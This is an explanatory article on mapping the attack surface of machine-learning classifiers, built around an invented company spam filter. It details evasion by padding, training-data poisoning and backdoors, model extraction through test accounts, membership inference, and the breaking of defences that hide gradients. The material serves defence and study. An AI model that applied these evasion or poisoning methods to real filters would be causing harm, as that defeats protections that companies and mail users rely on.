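# Attack-surface analysis for machine-learning classifiers, and the defences that harden existing ones

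## How a classifier works and what its attack surface is

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate messages, or files into malware and harmless software. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from examples that people have labelled, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Many classifiers protect something, so some people gain when they fail. In attack-surface analysis, a practice from software security, designers list the points where an outsider can influence a system or learn something from it, and choose which to close. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems, have proposed defences for the points that have to stay open, some of which can be applied to classifiers that companies already run.

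### A filter for company mail

Consider a company that filters its incoming mail. When a message arrives, a piece of code called the feature extractor turns it into a list of numbers, the features. Some features record words: 1 if the message contains "invoice", 0 if it does not. Others describe the sender. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and any message whose score reaches a fixed threshold goes to the junk folder. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the weights include these invented ones:

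| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sender's domain is less than a week old | +2.0 |
| Contains "urgent" | +1.2 |
| Contains "invoice" | +0.8 |
| Contains "minutes" | −0.6 |
| Contains "agenda" | −0.7 |
| The company has written to this sender before | −2.5 |

An urgent invoice from a new domain scores 4.0 and goes to junk, while the same text from a known supplier scores −0.5 and reaches the inbox.

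Training sets the weights. Every night a training job refits them to recent mail. Messages that users reported as spam are the spam examples, and messages they left in the inbox or moved out of the junk folder are the legitimate ones.

Two rates describe how well the filter works. The detection rate is the share of spam that it catches, so a filter that diverts 950 of 1,000 spam messages has a detection rate of 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it wrongly diverts, which is 0.2% if 20 of 10,000 legitimate messages end up in junk. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

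This filter is a linear model, which adds up weighted features. A tree ensemble runs each object through many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and combines their results. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer, so its output can depend on combinations of features that a single sum can't capture. All three can produce a score to compare with a threshold.

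Anyone who controls a mailbox behind the filter, such as a contractor, can test the filter by sending messages to that mailbox from outside and checking whether they land in the inbox or in junk. The tester learns the filter's verdict on each message but never its score.

### The attack surface in software security

Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, introduced the idea informally for Windows. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, found that the industry had no way to measure how much more secure a coming product was than the one on sale, so he counted opportunities for attack instead. His list for Windows had 17 kinds, including open network sockets, services running by default and enabled guest accounts, and he weighted each from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9.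 The scores allow comparison only between similar products, and Howard admitted that a developer could lower a score artificially by hiding many functions behind one counted item.

Analysts count exposure as well as look for bugs because nobody finds all the bugs. In *Attack Surface*, Howard assumes that any code may contain a vulnerability, however good it looks by the standards of the day. He therefore advises developers to run less code by default, let fewer untrusted users reach it, and limit the damage if it fails. He wanted the design document to include the attack surface, because if developers try to reduce it late, other features already depend on what they would remove.

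*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines the attack surface as a system's entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items. Entry points are the pieces of code that receive data from outside, directly or through other code, and exit points are the pieces that send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are stored files and records that both the system and the attacker can reach. To measure the attack surface, Manadhata and colleagues weight each of these by the harm an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of getting access to it.

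These definitions fit the mail filter quite well. The code that accepts messages is an entry point, and so is the feature extractor, which gets its data from that code. The verdict leaves through an exit point. The archive of user reports is untrusted data, so the training job that reads it is also an entry point, even though no outsider ever connects to that job. The message body takes the least effort to attack through, since anyone can send mail but only someone with a mailbox can file a report.

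Attacking ordinary software usually requires a fault in the code, but a training job with no faults will still learn from false reports, because it is designed to learn from reports.

### The attack surface of a system that learns

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, drew the attack surface around the whole path that data take, with the model as one component. A system collects data, processes them into features, runs the model, and passes the output to a person or another system that acts on it. Training adds a second route in. Their own examples are a car that recognises road signs and a detector of network intrusions. The mail filter has the same stages:

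| Stage | In the mail filter | What an outsider can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The mail server accepts a message | Choose the wording, layout and sending address |
| Processing | The feature extractor computes features | Write words so that people can read them and the extractor cannot |
| Model | The weights produce a score | Look for messages that score low |
| Output and action | The message goes to junk or the inbox | Watch verdicts through a test account |
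| Training | The nightly job refits the weights | File false reports |

Manadhata and colleagues stress that a large attack surface can contain few vulnerabilities and a small one many. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing define a vulnerability as an error or weakness in design, implementation or operation, and an attack as the means of exploiting one. In the mail filter, the message body is part of the attack surface. The vulnerability is that innocent words lower the score without limit, so enough of them will cancel any evidence of spam. The attack is to paste a few lines about a meeting's agenda and minutes under the fake invoice, which lowers the message's score from 4.0 to 2.7 and puts it in the inbox.

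A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the filter, it might describe a fraudster who wants one fake invoice to reach the accounts department, knows that the filter uses words and sender history, can send any message and owns a test account, but cannot access the company's servers. Changing the threat model does not change the attack surface. A dishonest administrator faces the same filter as the fraudster, but knows more about it and can reach more of it. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* distinguishes threat modelling, which finds weaknesses in a design, from attack-surface analysis, which identifies the parts that untrusted users can reach. The company requires both in its development process.

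### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an object so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. The padded invoice is an additive evasion attack, because the fraudster added harmless-looking content and removed nothing. Spam filters were early targets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces the demonstration of evasion against linear spam filters to two papers from 2004.

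In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the trained classifier makes errors. The fraudster could send fake invoices to the test account and move them out of junk every evening until the weight on "invoice" drops. An attacker can also use poisoning to make the filter useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack from 2008 in which researchers filled spam with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. They also report several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of messages.

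Model extraction means rebuilding a classifier, or a close copy, from its answers to queries. With a few thousand probe messages and their verdicts, the fraudster could fit his own linear model and practise on it. Extraction is often a step towards evasion. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an evasion against a substitute model and then uses it on the real one. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection in roughly this way, by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned on the real system. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration; it did not lead to attacks by criminals.

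Membership inference uses a model's answers to find out whether a given record was in its training data. A competitor with a copy of a confidential offer might test whether the company's mail filter was trained on that message, and so whether the company had received it. The attack harms privacy, but the filter can still sort mail correctly.

How much any of these attackers can do depends on what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, which for the filter are its weights and threshold. A black-box attacker can only query the model or study copies of it, like the fraudster with his test account. Definitions vary. Papernot and colleagues use "white-box" for any attacker with some information about the model or its training data, while Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for full knowledge and call the cases in between "gray-box". An attacker can get white-box access to a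 filter that ships as software to customers' machines, because anyone with enough patience can reverse-engineer it, though such access may seem unlikely for a company's mail server. Defenders also test against white-box attackers to learn how bad the worst case is.

### Real messages and lists of numbers

An attacker on the mail filter has to produce a message, but the model works on numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space Z, which contains the real objects an attacker can build, from the feature space X, which contains the vectors of values that the classifier takes as input. The feature extractor φ maps Z to X, so a message z has the features x = φ(z).

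To attack in feature space, the fraudster calculates a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ as harmless. This is easy if the model is linear and he knows its weights. Turning x + δ back into a message may not be easy, because φ usually has no inverse. Many messages share one vector, since the filter records whether "agenda" occurs but not where or how often. Other vectors match no message he could send. For example, he can't switch on the feature "the company has written to this sender before" by editing his message. Edits also change features he didn't mean to change. If he pastes in a paragraph for two of its words, he adds all the others too.

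Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on an attack that has to work on real objects. The attacker can use only the transformations available to him, so he can add text but cannot rewrite the headers that the company's server attaches. The object must keep its function, so an invoice still has to carry the account number for the payment. It must look plausible to a person who reads it. The attacker's changes must also survive any processing before the model runs, such as a step that strips out invisible text.

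Tests that ignore these constraints can make a classifier look weaker than it is, because they count vectors that nobody could send as successful attacks. Attackers can still evade classifiers within the constraints, however. Using a set of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced working malicious apps that evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a version hardened against evasion. Each app took minutes to produce.

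### Why ordinary training gives no protection

A training job looks for the classifier h with the smallest average loss on its n examples,

(1/n) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th message, yᵢ its label, and the loss a number that grows with the error. Nobody cares about those old messages for their own sake. The average stands in for the expected loss on future mail, and learning theory backs the substitution with a guarantee: given enough examples, the learned classifier will very probably do nearly as well on future data as the best classifier of its type. Papernot and colleagues point to the condition attached. Past and future data must come from the same source, a fixed probability distribution D.

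An attacker breaks that condition, since he chooses what he sends. Poisoning changes the data on the training side and evasion changes them afterwards.

Average accuracy also barely reflects errors on rare inputs. Suppose one message in 100,000 in the training data is spam padded with meeting notes. A filter that misclassifies every such message loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct the error. In regions of feature space with no training data, mistakes don't affect accuracy on that data, and Papernot and colleagues note that a classifier could reach 100% accuracy while being wrong throughout those regions. A fraudster who finds such a region can write all his mail to fall within it. The measured detection rate was accurate for past mail, but it doesn't limit how often his mail will get through.

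Nightly retraining helps somewhat, because the padded invoices that users report become training examples that night. But the fraudster can change the padding by morning, and Papernot and colleagues conclude that learning continuously from new data often increases exposure to poisoning. In the mail filter, an attacker can use the same report button to submit poisoned examples.

### Three degrees of effort

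Protecting a classifier therefore requires something in addition to ordinary training, and defences differ greatly in how much of an existing system they change.

The least disruptive defences work around the model, without retraining it or changing its weights. The company instead changes the filter's inputs, its outputs or the systems beside it. For example, it might cap the number of outside messages a mailbox can receive in an hour, which slows down anyone probing the filter through a test account. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits among the remedies for model extraction, but warn that determined and well-funded attackers get round them. The company can try such a measure on live mail and switch it off if users complain.

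Other defences keep the same learning method but change the training data or the rules for fitting the weights when the company retrains the classifier. For example, the company can remove suspicious reports before the nightly job runs, or use adversarial training, which adds attack examples with their correct labels to the training data. Because the weights change, the false-positive rate may change too, so the company has to check its threshold again. Adversarial training also takes more computing time and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, usually reduces accuracy on clean data.

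A defence of either sort is portable: a company can add it to an existing classifier without replacing the learning method.

The remaining defences require replacing the model. Formal verification, for instance, can prove that no change within stated limits alters a neural network's answer, but the tools support only certain operations and struggle with large networks. A company that wanted such a proof might have to replace its filter with one the tools can handle. It would then need to choose a new threshold and measure the false-positive rate again before it could tell whether the proof covered any changes a spammer would actually make.

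## How to map the attack surface step by step

Before a company chooses between putting limits around its filter, retraining it and replacing it, it needs to know which parts of the filter outsiders can reach. It can find out in seven steps:

1. Draw the path of the data from the raw object to the action that follows.
2. At each stage, write down who can write to it and who can read from it.
3. Describe each likely attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and costs.
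4. Name the attacks that this access makes possible, and the damage they would do.
5. Rank the attacks.
6. For each attack, decide whether to remove the access, limit it, harden the model or accept the risk.
7. Repeat the exercise when the system changes.

The first two steps record facts about the system that two careful people should agree on. From step 3 onwards, the company has to make judgements.

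### Who can write and who can read

The mail filter has two paths. One runs from an incoming message to the inbox or the junk folder, and the other runs from the users' folders back to the nightly training job. A diagram of only the first path would leave out attacks made through training.

"Write" in step 2 covers any influence over what a stage contains, however indirect, and "read" covers anything a person can learn from it.

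| Stage | Who can write to it | Who can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | Anyone who can send mail | Sender, recipient, administrators |
| Feature extraction | The company's developers; suppliers of the code libraries they use | Developers; anyone, where the code is open source |
| Training reports | Anyone with a mailbox; anyone whose mail users leave in the inbox | Administrators |
| Stored model | The training job; administrators | Administrators; anyone who can open a backup |
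| Verdict and score | The model | Verdict: anyone with a mailbox. Score: administrators |
| Action on the mail | The mail server; users who move messages | The recipient |

The row for training reports shows that spammers can write to the training data, which a list of user permissions would not reveal. A contractor can do it with the report button. A spammer without a mailbox only has to send messages that nobody reports, because the training job counts mail left in the inbox as legitimate.

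*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes how a spammer could prepare a filter to accept a planned sales pitch by first sending harmless messages made from the same words. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur can't tell the two apart, so if it learns to pass the harmless version, it will also pass the pitch. Barreno and colleagues note that the filter has to retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign begins, and that words that strongly indicate spam are harder to make acceptable. The timing is easy for the spammer if the filter retrains every night.

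### What the attacker wants and what it costs him

The company already has a threat model for the fraudster with the fake invoice, and in step 3 it adds the time and effort each evasion would take him. He can get his urgent invoice from 4.0 to below the threshold of 3 by pasting in "agenda" and "minutes", which takes a few seconds. He can also register a domain, wait a week and send the unaltered text, which then scores 2.0 because the +2.0 for a new domain no longer applies. The domain-age feature therefore only delays a patient fraudster by a week. To get the −2.5 for a known sender, he would have to break into a supplier's mailbox, which is much harder.

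Some attackers want the filter to block legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues describe an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to treat traffic to a competitor's web shop as an intrusion. Similarly, a bidder might want a mail filter to keep a rival's offer in junk until the deadline has passed.

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists attackers' motives, from financial gain to personal revenge, and their means, from those of a hobbyist to the almost unlimited resources of a state-sponsored group. A small company might leave state-sponsored groups off its map, as long as it records the omission. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues overestimate the attacker, as is usual in computer security.

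### From access to a decision

Steps 4 to 6 turn the access table into a list of decisions. The ranks below are one possible judgement for a company that worries most about paying fake invoices.

| Stage | Attack and damage | Rank | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw message | Pad or reword a fake invoice; the company may pay it | 1 | Harden the model, since mail has to come in |
| Feature extraction | Write words that people can read and the code cannot; the evidence of spam disappears | 3 | Clean up the text before extraction |
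| Training reports | Supply misleading examples; the filter passes planned spam or blocks real mail | 2 | Cap the examples from any one sender or mailbox |
| Stored model | Copy or replace the weights; the attacker can practise offline or control the filter | 6 | Use ordinary access controls |
| Verdict and score | Send test messages; the fraudster learns what gets through | 4 | Keep the score private and limit test messages |
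| Action on the mail | Get a rival's offer sent to junk; the company misses it | 5 | Keep junk readable and accept the remaining risk |

The stored model comes last because an attacker would first have to break into a server, even though losing the model would do the most damage. The company still has to protect it, but with measures it should already have for its other files.

Training reports rank high because a small amount of false data can do a lot of harm. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the statistical spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. For a filter that trains on 50,000 messages, that would be 500.

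Published methods for ranking attacks are rough. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) assign a severity to each type of attack. They rate evasion that gets a malicious email past a filter and poisoning aimed at particular examples as critical. They rate poisoning that ruins the data in general as important, which is less severe. A rating for an attack type can't account for what a given classifier protects. A company that depends on email, for example, might well reverse these ratings, because one fake invoice could do it less harm than an unusable filter.

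Analysts can score each threat separately using DREAD, a method that rates a threat from 1 to 10 based on its potential damage, how easily an attacker could discover, reproduce and carry it out, and how many users it would affect. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) warn that these subjective ratings can produce inconsistent results, and they use DREAD only for a quick first assessment.

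Breier and colleagues use weighted averages to score how well an organisation's safeguards protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same arithmetic can rank attacks, but the choice of weights can change the order. Suppose the padded invoice scores 4 out of 5 for damage and 5 for ease, while misleading training examples score 5 and 2. With equal weights, the invoice ranks higher, by 4.5 to 3.5. If damage carries 80% of the weight, the training examples rank higher, by 4.4 to 4.2. A company that keeps the ranking should also record the weights used to produce it.

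Breier and colleagues take four responses to a risk from ordinary risk management: mitigate it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. Removing access avoids the risk, while limiting access and hardening the model mitigate it. A company can transfer a risk by, for example, buying insurance against invoice fraud. Breier and colleagues complain that machine-learning specialists think almost only of building more robust models.

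Sometimes the best response involves no machine learning. Suppose the administrators plan to print each message's score in a header, so that the help desk can explain why a message went to junk. Anyone with a mailbox could then read the score. The fraudster sends his urgent invoice to the test account and sees 4.0, then adds the word "agenda" and sees 3.3. Both messages went to junk, so he would have learned nothing from the verdicts alone. From the scores he learns the exact weight of "agenda", −0.7, and he can learn the weight of another word with each further message. Marshall and colleagues' review questions include whether the model returns raw confidence scores or other output that someone could record and duplicate. The administrators can write the score to an internal log instead, where the help desk can still look it up.

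The planned header is also an example of step 7. Adding it would have left the filter's weights and threshold the same, but one cell in the access table would have changed from "administrators" to "anyone with a mailbox". Moving from nightly to immediate retraining would also change the map, since a spammer could then see the effect of each misleading example within minutes.

### What the published schemes add

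An analyst can do all seven steps with pencil and paper. The published schemes mostly supply names, questions and lists of known attacks, and different schemes help at different steps.

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, which they first published in a preliminary form in 2006 and extended in 2010. The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the classifier as it stands. The axis of security violation separates attacks on integrity, which let harmful objects through, from attacks on availability, which usually block harmless ones. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on one particular object to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. Together the axes give eight kinds of attack, and the mail filter is exposed to all of them:

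| Influence and violation | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one planned invoice | Train it to pass any of many variants |
| Causative, availability | Train it to block a rival's offer | Train it to block most legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen message | Disguise any spam |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox | Flood any of several inboxes |

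The table's availability rows are its most useful part, because designers who think only about spam getting in can easily forget them. The axes also help in assessing damage. Barreno and colleagues treat an attack as a game in which each side gains or loses from its errors and successes. Influence determines the order of moves, because a causative attacker acts before the defender trains. The other two axes determine where the harm falls. A targeted attack on integrity concentrates it on a few missed messages, while an indiscriminate attack on availability spreads it over a great deal of blocked mail. Membership inference does not fit the 2010 scheme, because it neither lets spam through nor blocks anything.

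In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues add privacy as a third goal and connect each attack to what an attacker has to control. They list six capabilities: control of the training data, the training labels, the model, the objects it classifies and the source code, and query access to the model. An analyst can use these to go from the access table to the name of an attack. The contractor with a test account controls both the text and the label of a training example. The spammer without a mailbox controls only the text and depends on users to leave it unreported. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning. A defence that checks who clicked the report button may stop the contractor, but it won't affect the spammer, who doesn't use the button.

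Their taxonomy also includes energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that make the model use more time or power than usual. Researchers have built these attacks against neural networks for images and text. If the company replaced its linear filter with a large neural network, it would need to add this attack to the row for raw messages.

Marshall and colleagues offer questions rather than categories, so that security engineers and data scientists can talk to each other without learning each other's field. They tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and its supplier. The questions that follow are whether the company could trace a bad example to the day it entered the data, whether it could isolate the example and retrain, and whether it could go back to an earlier model. A company whose nightly job overwrites the previous day's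 weights couldn't go back, but it can fix that by keeping copies.

STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme, sorts software threats into six types: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Mauri and Damiani adapt it to machine learning as STRIDE-AI. The analyst lists the assets, such as data sets, models and tools, and asks how each could fail. The analyst then matches each failure to a security property it breaks, and that property to a STRIDE threat. Mauri and Damiani redefine the properties for machine learning. For example, a training set is confidential if someone who observes the trained model can learn no more about any one entry than they could from a model trained with that entry replaced by a random one.

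Mauri and Damiani try the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them so that an outsider can't insert fake readings. The map shows that the company adds the labels later, on its own platform. An attacker there could flip the labels on genuine readings without invalidating the signatures. The mail filter has the same gap, because someone can dishonestly mark an email as "not spam" even when a digital signature proves which domain sent it.

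Mauri and Damiani also describe two large collections. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning analysed a generic learning system, listed 78 risks and picked out the top ten. Developers can check their own drawing against this list. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Its entries come from real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, so it can help in step 3, where the company has to judge what attackers are likely to try. Mauri and Damiani object that such catalogues are static lists of what attackers do, and that an analyst can't easily tell from them which properties of a particular asset are at risk.

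### What the law and standards require

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, classifiers that count as high-risk systems will soon need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions measures against poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake) and breaches of confidentiality, and calls for technical solutions that fit the system's risks and context. A company will struggle to choose such solutions without first listing the risks.

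These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It probably covers a classifier that sorts job applications, but not an ordinary mail filter.

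ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers mapping more directly. Developers and operators must analyse threats to their systems and repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting. They must keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Developers who offer outside customers an interface to the model must apply controls against attacks through it, such as a query rate limit. The standard lets operators weigh the cost of a control and their own tolerance of risk when making the choice in step 6.

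A standard binds a company only where a law or contract refers to it. There is also some doubt about whether ETSI's standard covers simple classifiers. Its scope expressly includes systems with deep neural networks, such as generative AI, but a linear mail filter has no such network. The standard's definition of an AI system is still broad enough to cover the filter, and its rules on threat analysis would make sense for the filter either way.

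### Whether mapping finds flaws

A good way to test mapping would be to give the same system to two groups of comparable teams, have only one group draw a map, and count the flaws each group found and the changes each made. Mauri and Damiani ran no such test of STRIDE-AI, and Marshall and colleagues report none for Microsoft's questions. Barreno and colleagues used their axes to construct effective attacks on SpamBayes, which is evidence that the axes can guide an expert's search, although these experts had devised the axes themselves. None of these works offers controlled evidence that a map leads to a safer classifier. Records of real attacks can't provide it either, because they don't show what would have happened with a better map.

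The remaining evidence comes from single cases, including the solar-power example. That example exposed a gap that a reviewer could overlook after seeing the signatures, but the people who found it were demonstrating their own method. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security practitioner mapped a small web service that recognises pictures of huskies. The map showed that the service did not limit how many images a visitor could submit, so an attacker could keep trying until one fooled the model. It also showed that if someone replaced the model file and denied it, the practitioner had no sure way to prove who had done it. The post lists these gaps as open and does not report whether anyone closed them, so it is better evidence that maps find flaws than that they change designs.

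In the same case, Microsoft's threat-modelling tool generated 96 threats from the drawing of this one small service. The author valued the list because it included things a person might forget, but found it repetitive, and reports that engineers commonly complain about the noise in such lists. The author chose nine of the threats to turn into attacks. The main text classes attacks that search for misclassified images as spoofing, while the appendix classes them as tampering. A team that divided its work by STRIDE category could therefore assign such an attack to two people or to nobody.

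Maps also miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Vassilev and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point, and count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Mauri and Damiani consider it infeasible to list every way a learned system can fail on the first try, so they advise analysts to keep updating the list. New attacks affect the access table less than the list of attacks. If researchers publish a new kind of poisoning, the company's record of who can write to the training data will still be correct, and the analyst only has to redo the later steps.

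A company that works only from machine-learning taxonomies may overlook ordinary break-ins. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security guides. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can get the stored model without knowing any machine learning. Marshall and colleagues warn that neglecting such conventional threats also makes specialised machine-learning attacks easier.

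Interactions between rows are harder to catch, because a table encourages people to consider one row at a time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the classifier to react to a hidden signal and later puts that signal into a harmful object. Against the mail filter, he might spend weeks sending harmless messages that all contain an invented reference code. Nobody reports them, and since no other mail contains the code, the filter gives it a strongly negative weight. Then he adds the code to a fake invoice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the objects to be classified. Someone who checked the training and message rows separately would see only harmless mail and an invoice with an odd reference number.

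The filter's own mistakes can feed back in a similar way. A padded invoice that reaches the inbox and goes unreported enters the training data that night as a legitimate example, so the next one scores a little lower. The analyst can find this loop by drawing an arrow from the action on the mail back to the training data, and then asking what an attacker could send along each arrow.

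## What counts as evidence that a defence works

A company hardening its filter can choose from many published defences. Their inventors usually report good results, but other researchers have overturned many of those results. A test can mislead if the simulated attacker doesn't know about the defence or does things no real attacker would do. Even with a well-designed attack, it can mislead if the testers compare the classifiers unfairly.

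### An attacker who knows the defence

Suppose the company makes its mail filter ignore the words "agenda" and "minutes". It then replays last month's padded invoices, which all used those words, and every one goes to junk. The test shows that the old attacks now fail, but a fraudster who learns of the change will pad his next invoice with other words from legitimate mail.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require the attacker to start after the defender has fully specified the defence, limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker may attack again. The defender may keep some things secret, such as the random numbers a classifier draws while it runs, but at a minimum the attacker should know the model's design and training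 method and be able to query it.

Testing a defence favours the attacker because one successful attack shows that the defence fails, while no number of failed attacks can show that it will hold. A defence that passes has resisted only the attacks that were tried, so the result depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break it.

### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the loss changes when that value changes slightly. In the linear mail filter, the weights supply this information directly. In a network that classifies photographs, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats:

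xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Here y is the correct label, α the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, Proj moves it back to that limit. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack.

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is zero, wrong or random, even if many images within the limit on pixel changes would still fool the classifier. A defence called thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with yes-or-no answers to whether it is above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on. A slight change in brightness usually changes none of the answers, so the attacker gets no direction to follow. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier kept 50% accuracy against the inventors' own attack, which could change each pixel by up to 3.1% of the brightness range.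 Athalye and colleagues kept the yes-or-no answers when classifying but replaced each with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

Randomness can also hide a gradient. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack on the full range of random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, which again reduced accuracy to 0%.

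A tree ensemble has no useful gradient even without a defence, because its score stays constant until the result of one of its yes-or-no tests changes, and then jumps. A tester who tried only gradient attacks might therefore call it robust, although a fraudster with a test account could still find the words that change its classification.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

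- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks that don't use the gradient work better than attacks that do.
- Attacks fail even when the tester removes the limit on changes.
- Random guessing finds evasions that the gradient attack missed.
- A looser limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The results for a version of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training already showed one of the signs. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under the inventors' white-box attack but only 67% on images built against a different model, although an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. The absence of all five signs is weaker evidence than the presence of one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient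 test, although some defences hide gradients without showing these signs.

### How published defences fared

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attackers, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and six of these failed completely and one partly under the threat models in their own papers. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below its claimed accuracy.

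By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences and got past all of them using only known techniques. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. The defences' designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack.

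*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports attacks that defeat 13 published defences. The 13 were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. It also comes mostly from image classifiers and tiny changes to pixels, whereas a spammer can add whole paragraphs. What matters for a mail filter is that competent people who tried to break their own defences stopped too early, so a test by somebody with no stake in the defence deserves more weight. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past published defences for language models.

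### What real attackers do

The tests so far assume a skilled attacker who can compute gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that such attackers are a poor guide to what a company should fix. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has documented a real attack that used gradients.
2. Cheap tricks already work against classifiers in use.
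3. Attackers face a whole system, which may tell them little about the model.
4. Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal.

They conclude that defenders, whose time is also limited, should deal with the likeliest attacks first.

As evidence that gradient attacks are absent in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. The claim is also hard to check, because nobody can tell from a finished phishing page whether its maker used a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

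The evidence on simple tricks comes from a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were just unlike anything in its training data, but researchers closely examined 100 of the others. They found an altered style of company name on 25, a blurry logo on 23 and cropping on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Yuan, Hao and colleagues reused the 100 pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). They point out that nobody can confirm which tricks the attackers intended or which confused the detector. They also describe the 9,000 as pages the detector missed, while Apruzzese and colleagues say that it passed them to human experts. If the experts caught them, the pages show what confuses a detector but not what reaches a victim.

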